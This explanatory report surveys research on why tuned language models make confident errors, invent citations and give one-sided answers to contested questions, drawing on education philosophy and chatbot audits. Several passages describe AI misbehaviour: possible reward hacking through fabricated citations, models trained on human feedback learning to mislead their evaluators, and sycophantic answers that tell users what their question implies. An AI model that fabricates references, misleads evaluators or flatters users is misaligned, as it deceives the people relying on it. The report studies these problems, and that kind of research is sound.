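A tuned model normally receives a question inside conversation markers, while a base model receives plain text. The format itself might make the tuned model more confident. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a prompt with only the question and a cue to answer.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
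| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the bare prompt, the tuned models still made between 4.1 and 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues give the range as 4.1 to 6.0 in their introduction, but that range leaves out Mistral. They conclude that the changed parameters account for most of the increase, but by their counts, about 51% of it remained without the chat format for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The changed parameters clearly matter, but the format matters about as much or more. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two solved examples.

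These counts, in which Qwen3 8B went from 92 confident errors to 924, also differ from those in the main comparison, where it went from 50 to 1,768. The accuracy figures conflict more seriously, because tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair in the main comparison but raises it by 9 to 15 points in a breakdown by question set. Confidence changes in the same direction throughout, so the study supports a conclusion about confidence but not about accuracy.

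Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, so the change can be followed stage by stage. The 8-billion-parameter version began as a Llama 3.1 base model with 63 confident errors. Training on example dialogues raised the count to 258, DPO to 621, and training on checkable answers to 852. DPO added 363 of the 789 additional errors, more than either of the other stages. But those two stages together added 426 without using comparisons between answers, so preference tuning is only part of the cause.

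The measure can easily mislead, as a second series of models based on Mistral 7B shows. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on example dialogues, then rose to 655 after DPO. The count fell because the model had started to answer in sentences of about ten tokens, not because it had become more cautious. Ordinary words in those sentences, such as "official", have many alternatives, which pulled the average probability below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the dialogue-trained model made 1,473 confident errors, compared with the base model's 1,341.

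Huang and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the first token, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. In the Mistral series it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70. This is weak evidence, because a model that begins most answers with "The" would have low first-token entropy whatever it knew. The Tülu series is more informative because its answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, and its entropy also fell each time, from 3.63 to 1.94 overall.

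### Where in the network the confidence appears

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral 7B, and converts the last layer's activity into a score for each token. The logit lens applies this conversion to earlier layers to show which token would score highest if the network stopped there. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a score lead of 0.3 makes the top token about 1.35 times as likely as the runner-up, and a lead of 4 makes it about 55 times as likely.

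In Mistral 7B, the lead stayed at or below 0.3 through the first 26 layers and then passed 4 within about three layers. It grew in nearly the same way for confident errors and confident right answers. The base model's rare confident errors also showed this pattern, because Huang and colleagues selected only answers that ended at 0.95 or above. The analysis shows where high confidence forms, but it reveals little about what tuning changed.

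Some information about correctness survives tuning inside the network, but little of it reaches the output probabilities that software can read. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of the middle layers to distinguish confident right answers from confident errors. After ten rounds of DPO, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as in the base model. The tuned Mistral's output probability reached only 0.66 on a similar task.

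The model came closer to the right answer when the fact was better known. On the quiz questions, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the tens of thousands in the vocabulary. On the more obscure Wikidata questions, it ranked around 16th in Qwen and 42nd in Mistral, so switching to the model's second choice would rarely correct the error.

### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

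The DPO loss for one pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred answer and the rejected one. Writing out σ and differentiating gives

$$L(\Delta)=\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right),\qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta}=-\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

Since the exponential is positive for every finite gap Δ, the loss never reaches zero, and a larger gap always lowers it. The loss is 0.693 at βΔ = 0, 0.127 at 2, and 0.018 at 4. Training therefore has no point at which the model has learned the preference well enough and can stop.

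The push weakens quickly as the gap Δ grows. If training could move Δ directly, Δ would grow at the rate β/(1 + e^{βΔ}), and βΔ would eventually increase as the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of training time would then add about 0.7 to βΔ.

The loss has no stopping point because it treats each comparison as unanimous. Suppose 73% of raters preferred one answer and the data recorded the split. The loss would be −0.73 log σ(βΔ) − 0.27 log σ(−βΔ), which is lowest at βΔ ≈ 1 and rises if the gap widens further. When the data records only one verdict per pair, the loss doesn't account for the raters who would have disagreed. Training on example dialogues has a similar limit, because people phrase the same reply in different ways and the best prediction leaves some probability for each phrasing.

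Huang and colleagues apply the derivation to facts the model never learned. If the starting model assigns two candidate answers equal probability, nothing it learned justifies favoring one, but DPO still opens a gap between them. This result covers only the answers in the training pairs. The gap can also widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, without the preferred one approaching certainty. Explaining confident errors on new questions requires assuming that the large gaps carry over, and the evidence for that is experimental.

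Huang and colleagues started from the tuned Mistral 7B, which made 1,615 confident errors, and trained it further on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass raised the count only to 1,630. It was 2,409 after eight passes and 2,137 after ten, and by then accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 42.9%. Endlessly widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers is therefore mainly a problem of repeated training, at least with this small dataset. In Tülu 3, the DPO stage more than doubled the number of confident errors.

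### Putting a ceiling on the gap

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to stop rewarding the model once the gap is wide enough. Their bounded version of DPO uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M)\bigr),\qquad M=M_0\,\exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\log|\mathcal V|}\right)$$

where H_ref is the starting model's entropy at the first token and |𝒱| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling *M*, a larger gap no longer changes the loss and the pair stops affecting the model. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 if the starting model was certain of its first token and about 1.4 if it had no preference at all. The model may thus become very sure only where it was already fairly sure.

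After eight passes, the bounded version made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 made by standard DPO. After ten, it made 1,480, fewer than the model it started from, and accuracy held at 47.6%. After one pass the reduction was only 2.4%, because few leads had reached the ceiling. The bound made no useful difference to Qwen3 8B, whose leads weren't growing under standard DPO. Calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes. The method limits further damage from long preference tuning but leaves most of the gap between base and tuned models.

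Changes made when the model answers removed few confident errors unless they also removed many right answers. Huang and colleagues required each method to keep at least 97% of the confident right answers, and the best method that did so removed 8.3% of confident errors. When they dropped that requirement, telling Qwen3 8B to say "I do not know" unless it was confident removed 75% of its confident errors and 35% of its right answers. An operator might accept that loss if mistakes would do serious harm. Asking the Tülu model to review its own answers removed nearly all its confident errors, but also 98% of its right answers.

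It is unknown how far these results extend to the leading commercial chatbots. The tested models are small and open, and their answers were a few words long. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a commercial model without access to its base version and its probabilities, and developers seldom publish the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An earlier exception was OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which showed that fine-tuning had harmed the model's calibration.

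### Trust in its own answers

Users also can't see a model's probabilities, only how sure its answer sounds. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) examined both kinds of confidence in six pairs of base and tuned models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

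They first read off the probability that each model gave to the options A to D. Averaged over the six pairs, calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.220 with it. The format accounted for about a sixth of the increase, a far smaller share than in Huang and colleagues' counts, possibly because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter in either format, so the conversation markers have less effect on it. Accuracy rose at the same time, from 68.1% to 71.8% and then 72.9%, so calibration can worsen without the model becoming less knowledgeable.

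Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next asked the model how confident it was that each option was correct, presenting one option at a time. When models replied with a percentage, calibration was already poor before tuning, with an average error of 0.39 for base models, and worse afterwards, at 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format.

One experiment placed an answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. Tuned models were 18 percentage points more confident, on average, when the answer appeared to be their own. When they rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and the ratings were converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. The effect also appeared in arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points for percentages and 22 for the verbal scale.

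The models had not chosen these answers; the researchers inserted all four options. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence levels should add up to 100%. The totals were 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have written only if it had been sure, but they did not test this explanation directly. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

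A developer can use the effect by moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence level. This needs no retraining, and it reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the question was asked. The method doesn't help a user who asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation, because the answer is still in the model's turn.

### Tuning and invented citations

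Neither experiment shows how often tuned models invent things in longer answers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied citations, where researchers can check whether the cited work exists. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure, and a made-up reference might be an example if training rewards answers that look well supported. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before querying any model.

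The 900 questions covered US federal case law, medicine and other academic literature. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but little-cited works, and a third had no real work to cite. Naboulsi put them to twelve models from three series, each with a base model and three later stages. Two of the series were Tülu 3 and one was OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Software checked the 40,840 resulting citations against scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search reviewed any that the databases had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

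Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, tuning did not reliably raise fabrication more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. When Naboulsi added three more models to improve the test's power, the estimated increase was slightly less steep for obscure works. Naboulsi had expected the steepest increase for these works because a real citation exists and the pressure to fake one is greatest. If models instead fabricate only because they can't recall the right reference, obscure works and non-existent ones should give similar results, since the model can't produce a correct reference for either.

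Fabrication rose for every kind of question. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the final stage, or from 8.1% to 44.8% when all fifteen models are included. Most of the rise came before the models were trained on preferences, as did much of the change in Tülu 3's confident errors. The odds of a fabricated citation (the chance that an answer has one divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 10 times the base model's after training on example dialogues and 17 times after preference training (DPO). The last stage did not raise them further.

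Base models fabricated few references because they rarely cited anything. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, against 76% for the final version. Tuning taught the models to supply references without giving them a way to check that the references existed.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated fabrication rate in tuned models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%, while in the three original base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they stopped citing. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, the rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, as it did in the tuned models. Longer answers have more room for references, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Tuned models fabricated 28 percentage points less often with that prompt than with the one asking for citations. Much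 of the effect came from the models citing more works, which gave them more chances to invent one.

These rates are approximate. When checked against one person's labels, the grading process caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated actually were. It also became more likely to call a citation fabricated partway through the work. Still, such errors can't easily explain differences of 40 points.

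Naboulsi's conclusion on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". A model that simply follows instructions and can't check its references would produce the same results. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed.

The study did find that a model's internal activity may be useful for detecting citations it has fabricated. A classifier trained on the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 distinguished fabricated citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same task. The 0.89 result agrees with the evidence from Mistral's middle layers that tuning leaves some information about correctness in place, though a developer would have to train a detector for the particular kind of error.

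### Why raters would reward assurance

Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors partly to people's preference for assertive answers. Their experiments don't test this, and DPO's growing gap would appear even if raters chose only on accuracy. A preference for assertive answers would matter more for wording, because it could train a model to drop "I think" from low-confidence answers.

Raters have understandable reasons to prefer confident answers. Checking an answer takes time, and a fabricated reference looks the same as a real one to someone who doesn't look it up. People who sound confident often do know the subject. An unhedged answer is also more useful when it is right, and a rater who can't tell whether it is right may assume that it is.

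*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that the human comparisons used for fine-tuning were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A reward model can pick up the same bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models used for reinforcement learning often gave higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they were correct, and that this trained the chatbot to be overconfident. Leng and colleagues responded by calibrating the reward model. Other researchers trace part of the miscalibration to preference collapse, the loss of minority answers during tuning.

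Preference tuning can turn a slight bias among raters into a large one in the model. Suppose raters prefer "The line opened in 1887" to "I think the line opened in 1887" 57% of the time, which gives the confident wording a lead of about 0.3 in the reward model's score. If the starting model used both wordings equally often and β is 0.1, ideal preference tuning would make the confident wording about 20 times as common as the hedged one. The model would then hedge about 5% of the time, even though raters preferred the hedged wording 43% of the time.

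Surface features other than assurance could also earn a reward. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on Tülu 3 answers, half of them from tuned models, and then used it to compare pairs of OLMo 2 answers. The scorer's only inputs were the number of citations in an answer and how plausible their format, authors and venues looked. It scored the tuned model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both had the same number of citations. This means it was responding to quantity and hardly at all to how scholarly the references looked. No person rated these answers, so the result shows how a crude reward could favour a model that fabricates more, but not that a real reward did.

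Naboulsi also cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to. That is closer to direct evidence, because the training changed how convincing the evaluators found the models.

Users appear to share the raters' difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on two studies from 2024, write that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant. In a 2026 study at Radboud University, people found a fluent chatbot that made errors as credible as a curt one that answered correctly. Fluency differs from confidence, so this result is only indirect evidence about confident wording. But it suggests that manner can make up for mistakes when people judge credibility, and a reward model trained on such judgments would learn to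 reward manner too.

### When tuning reduces fabrication

Fine-tuning can also make models fabricate less. Ouyang and colleagues compared their tuned models with GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. GPT-3 added made-up information 41% of the time and the tuned models 21%. The supplied text gives the model the correct information and lets raters check the answer without outside research. Neither is true when a user asks an open question and wants references.

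Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline to answer. It made GPT-5-mini willing to leave SimpleQA questions unanswered, and it led models to fabricate less as a stated risk threshold rose. Its effect therefore depends on whether the examples and rewards encourage a model to stay close to a source, admit ignorance, or supply whatever the user asked for.

In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice test, tuned models in the chat format made fewer errors on average than base models, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. The average base model would get about 319 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the average tuned model about 271.

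## Contested questions and one-sided answers

A program can mark "Guillermo del Toro" as a wrong answer to who directed *Star Wars*, because everyone agrees that George Lucas did. People also ask chatbots what killed the dinosaurs and whether divorce is bad for society, and those questions have no agreed answer to check against. A chatbot can answer such a question without inventing anything and still mislead the reader by presenting one position as if informed people held no other.

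An answer misleads in this way only if the question is really open. Philosophers of education have argued since at least 1971 about how to tell which questions are open, because teachers face the same choice. They can teach directively, trying to persuade the class of an answer, or non-directively, helping the class understand the positions without promoting any.

### Three tests for an open question

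Charles Bailey proposed the simplest test, the behavioural test, in 1971. Under this test, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. The test is easy to apply, but it counts far too many questions as controversial. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, points out that it would make the Holocaust a suitable subject for classroom debate, since some people deny that it happened. In 2014, some Californian eighth-graders received such an assignment.

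*Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) recounts two objections that the philosopher Robert Dearden made in 1981 to the behavioural test, which treats a question as open whenever people dispute it. First, children argue about spellings and capital cities, which a dictionary or an atlas would settle. Second, if every dispute makes a question open, truth is reduced to whatever some group believes. Michael Hand, who took up Dearden's case in 2008, thought the objection about children weak, because a quarrel over capital cities is still a real dispute. He added that the test also misses the many questions that have no established answer but are too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about.

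Dearden proposed an epistemic test instead. A question is open if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". By reason he meant the public knowledge and standards of proof that people have developed at a given time, so a question can be open at one time and closed at another. For example, people can no longer legitimately disagree about many features of the far side of the moon, as they once could. Hand defended this test by arguing that the purpose of schooling is to teach students to accept a claim only if the evidence for it is adequate. He concluded that teachers should treat a question as open only where the evidence leaves it open.

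Someone still has to judge what reason allows. Dearden recognised that serious people may disagree about whether a matter is controversial, and he had no solution. Bertucio develops this objection using the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern moral debate has no shared standards for settling anything. If MacIntyre is right, calling a moral question settled only expresses the speaker's preferences, and the epistemic test becomes the behavioural one, with the majority or the loudest people deciding. Hand had answered an earlier, similar objection by saying that conscientious people do reach agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio doubts this for abortion and euthanasia, but accepts that the epistemic test works fairly well for scientific questions. Hand was still defending the test in *Revisited* (2026).

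Few people can assess the evidence on questions of fact themselves. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, recommends that teachers look to agreement among the relevant experts. Independent agreement among experts adds confidence in the same way that people who work through a complicated sum separately have more reason to trust their result if they all get the same one. Anders and Shudak likewise count a question as open if the authorities in the field cannot agree. But a lone researcher can be right before colleagues agree. Tillson allows that Darwin may have known that species evolve by natural selection while other experts were still divided.

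Under the political test, in the version Hand described and rejected, a moral question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy don't entail an answer. Anders and Shudak use divorce to show that this test is unstable. Under public values, divorce was once wrong, then an open question, and is now permissible, so teachers following the test would have given opposite answers in different decades. Hand also argued that limits on what a state may enforce have no bearing on what a teacher may advise. The same holds for a chatbot, which gives information and cannot compel anyone.

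Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy offered a different political test in *The Political Classroom* (2015). They count an issue as open if it is live in elections, courts and legislatures, because students need to be ready for debates that will have consequences, even if some of the positions are irrational. This is a good reason to teach policy debates, but the test is a poor guide to facts because a party can put a falsehood in its platform. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, finds that the behavioural and political tests both fail on conspiracy theories, and that the epistemic test is necessary but not sufficient for them. Some liberals would have public schools promote only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

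The epistemic test therefore fits chatbots best for questions of fact. Public and political disagreement is still useful to know about, because it indicates what a user may already have heard.

### Questions that look alike

According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes among experts alone from disputes between experts and much of the public. She uses "maximum controversy" only for questions that also stir strong feelings and concern the public. A chatbot needs a few more distinctions, because questions that seem equally disputed can call for different answers.

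Experts may disagree about one part of a subject and agree about the rest. Tillson observes that nobody can reasonably doubt that dinosaurs existed, but a reasonable person can reject a given account of their extinction. A chatbot has no reason to hedge about whether dinosaurs existed, but when asked what killed them, it should name the asteroid strike as the leading explanation, mention the huge volcanic eruptions that some researchers think played a larger part, and say what evidence each side relies on.

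Some questions have no competing positions because the evidence is too thin for anyone to hold one. Suppose a user asks how many passengers a small railway carried on its opening day, and no ticket records survive. Any exact figure would be a fabrication. A good chatbot would say that the number is unknown, give whatever is known (perhaps the number of carriages), and offer at most a rough range, with the reasoning behind it.

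The public is divided over whether vaccines cause autism, but the relevant experts agree that they don't. A good reply says so and adds that large studies have looked for a link and not found one. Tillson thinks teachers shouldn't raise the question with a class that has never wondered about it, because asking suggests a doubt, but should address the belief where it exists. Someone who asks a chatbot has probably met the claim already, so the reply should also explain where the idea came from. The education magazine Kappan gives the severity of the coronavirus as a similar case.

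Other answers depend on place. Press Gazette reports that in tests by the BBC, ChatGPT and Perplexity said that rises in the energy price cap applied across the United Kingdom, although they did not apply in Northern Ireland. The chatbot only has to name the places where the rise applies, since there are no rival positions to set out. Answers can also depend on definitions. If unemployment has risen on one official measure and fallen on another, a good answer names both measures.

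The question "Is divorce bad for society?" is only partly factual. Researchers can measure what happens to children's schooling and adults' incomes after a divorce, but the answer also depends on how much weight a society should give to stable families and how much to people's freedom to leave a marriage, which research can't measure. A good answer gives the findings, then sets out the main views on how to weigh stability against freedom.

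### What makes an answer one-sided

A one-sided answer gives only one of the seriously supported positions on a contested question. For example, saying that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, without mentioning volcanoes, is one-sided. An answer can firmly state that dinosaurs existed without being one-sided, because no other position has serious support.

How confident an answer sounds is separate from how many positions it covers. "An asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs" is hedged, but it doesn't tell the reader what else might have killed them. An answer can also cover competing explanations and say with some confidence that one is stronger. A chatbot that learns to write "probably" more often may therefore be just as one-sided as before.

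A slanted selection of true facts is harder to catch. Suppose an answer names both explanations, then gives four findings that support the asteroid and only the problems with the volcanic account. Every statement is true and both positions appear, so the answer is not one-sided by this definition and will pass an audit that only checks which positions appear. It may still leave much the same impression as a one-sided answer. Slant can affect settled questions too. For example, a description of a vaccine might list every side effect but not how rare each one is.

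Tillson uses the term "micro-directivity" for the small ways a teacher can slant a classroom discussion. A teacher says "that's right" to one pupil and raises an eyebrow at another, or challenges one comment and leaves the next unchallenged. A chatbot can produce a similar effect by writing that one side "has shown" something while the other "claims" it.

A refusal leaves the reader uninformed without giving a position. Refusals can still be biased as a group if a chatbot freely discusses one party's record and declines to discuss the other's, but only someone who compares many answers would notice.

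All these definitions depend on the text of the answer. Hand instead defines directive teaching by the teacher's intention to persuade, and Tillson objects that two teachers could then behave identically with only one of them at fault. The objection is even stronger for chatbots, since users and auditors can read an answer but have no agreed way to determine what a chatbot intends.

### False balance and the Letby reply

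False balance means presenting a settled question as open, or a weak position as equal to a strong one. *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes a well-known example from research the BBC carried out in December 2024. Asked whether Lucy Letby, a British neonatal nurse, was innocent, Google's Gemini replied that it was "up to each individual to decide". As Nieman Lab noted, the reply left out her convictions for murder and attempted murder.

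Omitting the convictions is the more serious fault, because a reader who didn't know of them would think that no court had reached a verdict. The wording is also wrong, because guilt is not a matter of personal choice even when people dispute the evidence. Someone who thinks the jury made a mistake thinks that Letby is innocent regardless of what anyone else believes.

The case has become more disputed since then. In early December 2026 the convictions still stood, and Letby was serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, was reviewing the convictions. In July it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal inquiry on 21 August, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’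 of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. In September the judge who led a public inquiry into the hospital concluded that some of the killings could have been prevented, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. In November Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence, as IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports.

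Her guilt is an open question by the behavioural test, since people plainly disagree about it. It is arguably also open by Hess and McAvoy's test, because an official body is examining the convictions. The epistemic test is harder to apply because it depends on medical evidence that few outsiders can assess, and the existence of a review is not evidence of innocence.

A chatbot can answer well without settling who is right. In three or four sentences, it can say that juries convicted Letby, that the convictions stand, that the commission is reviewing them, and what her lawyers dispute. Gemini's reply would be as poor now as it was in 2024, even though there is now more disagreement to report.

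### Whether to say which side is stronger

Once a chatbot has recognised an open question and set out the positions, it could stop there or go on to say which position the evidence favours.

Writing about religious belief, Hand argues that where the evidence is ambiguous, a teacher who persuades a class must have relied on something besides evidence, unless the class takes the teacher for an authority. Tillson disagrees, because a teacher can offer reasons that make a belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable. He still thinks the teacher should not press the belief, because doing so gives students more confidence than the evidence warrants and closes off alternatives that may be true. The worry is greater for a chatbot than for a teacher, since one widely used model may repeat a mistaken verdict to millions of people.

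One argument for giving readers a verdict is that they may not be able to weigh the evidence themselves. Tillson writes that questions such as the age of the universe are "hardly well treated" by giving people the arguments and telling them to choose. Much of the world's population still rejects the best-supported views on evolution and global warming, which he attributes to people not understanding the evidence or how to assess it. The argument is stronger when the stakes are high. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer whose doctor knew that smoking causes cancer but never told him because he hadn't asked. Most people would think the doctor had done wrong.

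Neutrality can also mislead. Hand argues that if teachers stay neutral on everything people dispute, students will conclude that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. Warnick and Smith replied in 2014 that pupils who get a mathematics problem without its solution understand that a solution exists and that the teacher wants them to find it. That reply is fair for classrooms but applies poorly to chatbots. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually wants the answer and has little reason to suspect that the chatbot is withholding it, so they are likely to take a neutral reply to mean that nobody knows.

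Warnick and Smith propose a middle course, "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher states the view that seems most reasonable, gives the reasons, and invites the class to consider how it might be wrong. Tillson accepts this for some questions but objects to using the same tone for all of them, because students would end up as confident about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they lived. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives a verdict should say how strongly the evidence supports it.

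Both policies have drawbacks when experts later change their minds. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. Evidence from the ocean floor persuaded most of them in the 1960s. In 1950, a chatbot that gave only the majority view would have told its users something false. A chatbot that presented both positions as equals would have included the correct one, but the same policy would have given equal standing to many fringe ideas that were wrong.

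A better answer would have given a verdict and the reasons for it. In 1950, it could have said that most geologists rejected continental drift because they knew of no force that could move a continent, and that they explained matching fossils on different continents by land bridges that had since sunk. That would have been true at the time, and readers could have seen from the reasons what kind of discovery would change the verdict.

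A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the strength of the majority. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions on which most experts favour one side, and suppose it turns out later how often they were right. The Brier score, where lower is better, compares three ways of answering:

| Way of answering | Majority right on 90 | Majority right on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| States the majority view as certain | 0.10 | 0.40 |
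| Treats both sides as equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives the majority view 90% or 60% confidence | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Treating the sides as equal scores much worse than overstating the verdict when the majority is nearly always right, and much better when the majority is right only slightly more often than not. Graded confidence has the lowest (best) score in both columns, though only slightly lower than the better of the other two. Its larger advantage is that readers learn from it that some of the verdicts will be wrong, which they can't learn from flat statements.

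A real chatbot doesn't have these figures, and nobody has a reliable record of how often expert majorities turn out to be right in each field. Its account of expert opinion may also be out of date. A chatbot trained in 1955 and still in use in 1970 would have kept reporting that most geologists reject continental drift. Developers who write rules for disputed topics could ask chatbots to date any consensus they report, so that a reader in 1970 would at least know to check whether it had changed.

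## What audits of deployed chatbots have found

Gemini's reply about Lucy Letby shows that a deployed chatbot can mishandle a disputed question, but a single reply doesn't show how often this happens. Auditors estimate the frequency by asking chatbots many questions and grading the answers. Their figures depend heavily on how they word the questions and what they count as a fault.

### One-sided answers in DeepTRACE

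In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine publicly available systems. Five were deep-research modes, which search the web in several steps and write a long report with citations. The other four, GPT-5's web search and the answer services of You.com, Perplexity and Bing, search and then write a shorter reply. Specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions on topics from ProCon, a website that lists arguments for and against contentious proposals.

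A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it, or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. The model also rated how confident the wording sounded on a five-point scale, and one-sided answers with the top rating counted as overconfident.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer | Relevant statements |
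|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 141.6 | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 52.7 | 45.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30.1 | 22.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 23.9 | 12.4% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 36.7 | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 34.9 | 41.1% |

The deep-research modes gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the debate questions, but overconfident answers to fewer than 20%. This fits the earlier point that hedging is separate from covering several positions. Copilot gave one-sided answers most often, but none of them received the top confidence rating.

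Copilot's result also exposes a weakness in the scoring, which counts an answer as one-sided if all its statements are neutral. A reply that only described how countries regulate bottled water would fail in the same way as a reply that argued only for a ban. Copilot's mild wording and small share of relevant statements are what one would expect if many of its answers were neutral. Venkit and colleagues don't report how many one-sided answers took a side and how many took none.

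The rule can also be too lenient. An answer with 29 statements for a ban and one against passes, even if the one against is a minor concession. Long answers are more likely to include such a statement, so the systems' scores are hard to compare. Gemini's average answer had about three relevant statements, which leaves little room for both sides. GPT-5's deep-research answers averaged about 124, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions failed. If its debate answers were about as long as its others, they didn't fail because they were too short.

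A likelier reason is the wording of the questions. One asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and another asked why we should ban bottled water. Someone who asks for reasons to ban something is asking for one side, and a chatbot that gives it is doing what the person asked. Venkit and colleagues also show GPT-5's answer to the opposite question, why we should not ban bottled water. GPT-5 argued that bottled water has a smaller environmental footprint than other packaged drinks, that students at one university bought other bottled drinks after a ban, and that bans cost jobs. It also acknowledged that a ban aims to reduce plastic waste. Whether the answer passes depends on whether the judge labels that acknowledgement an argument for the other side or neutral background.

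Venkit and colleagues regard such pairs of answers as sycophantic, an explanation best considered with the evidence on preference tuning. The pairs are a practical problem because two people who ask the same chatbot opposite questions about bottled water can each get a long, referenced case for the view they started with. But the audit's rates apply only to slanted questions. They don't show what share of the answers users receive are one-sided, because nobody knows how many users ask slanted questions, and the audit did not put neutral versions to the same systems.

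The judge's reliability adds some uncertainty. Two people rated the confidence of 100 answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.72 with the judge's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's instructions defined the top rating as language that is "very clear and confident", so a clearly written answer might score highly even if it hedged. Venkit and colleagues report no such check of the "for" and "against" labels, on which the one-sidedness figures depend.

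### Older results in the same audit

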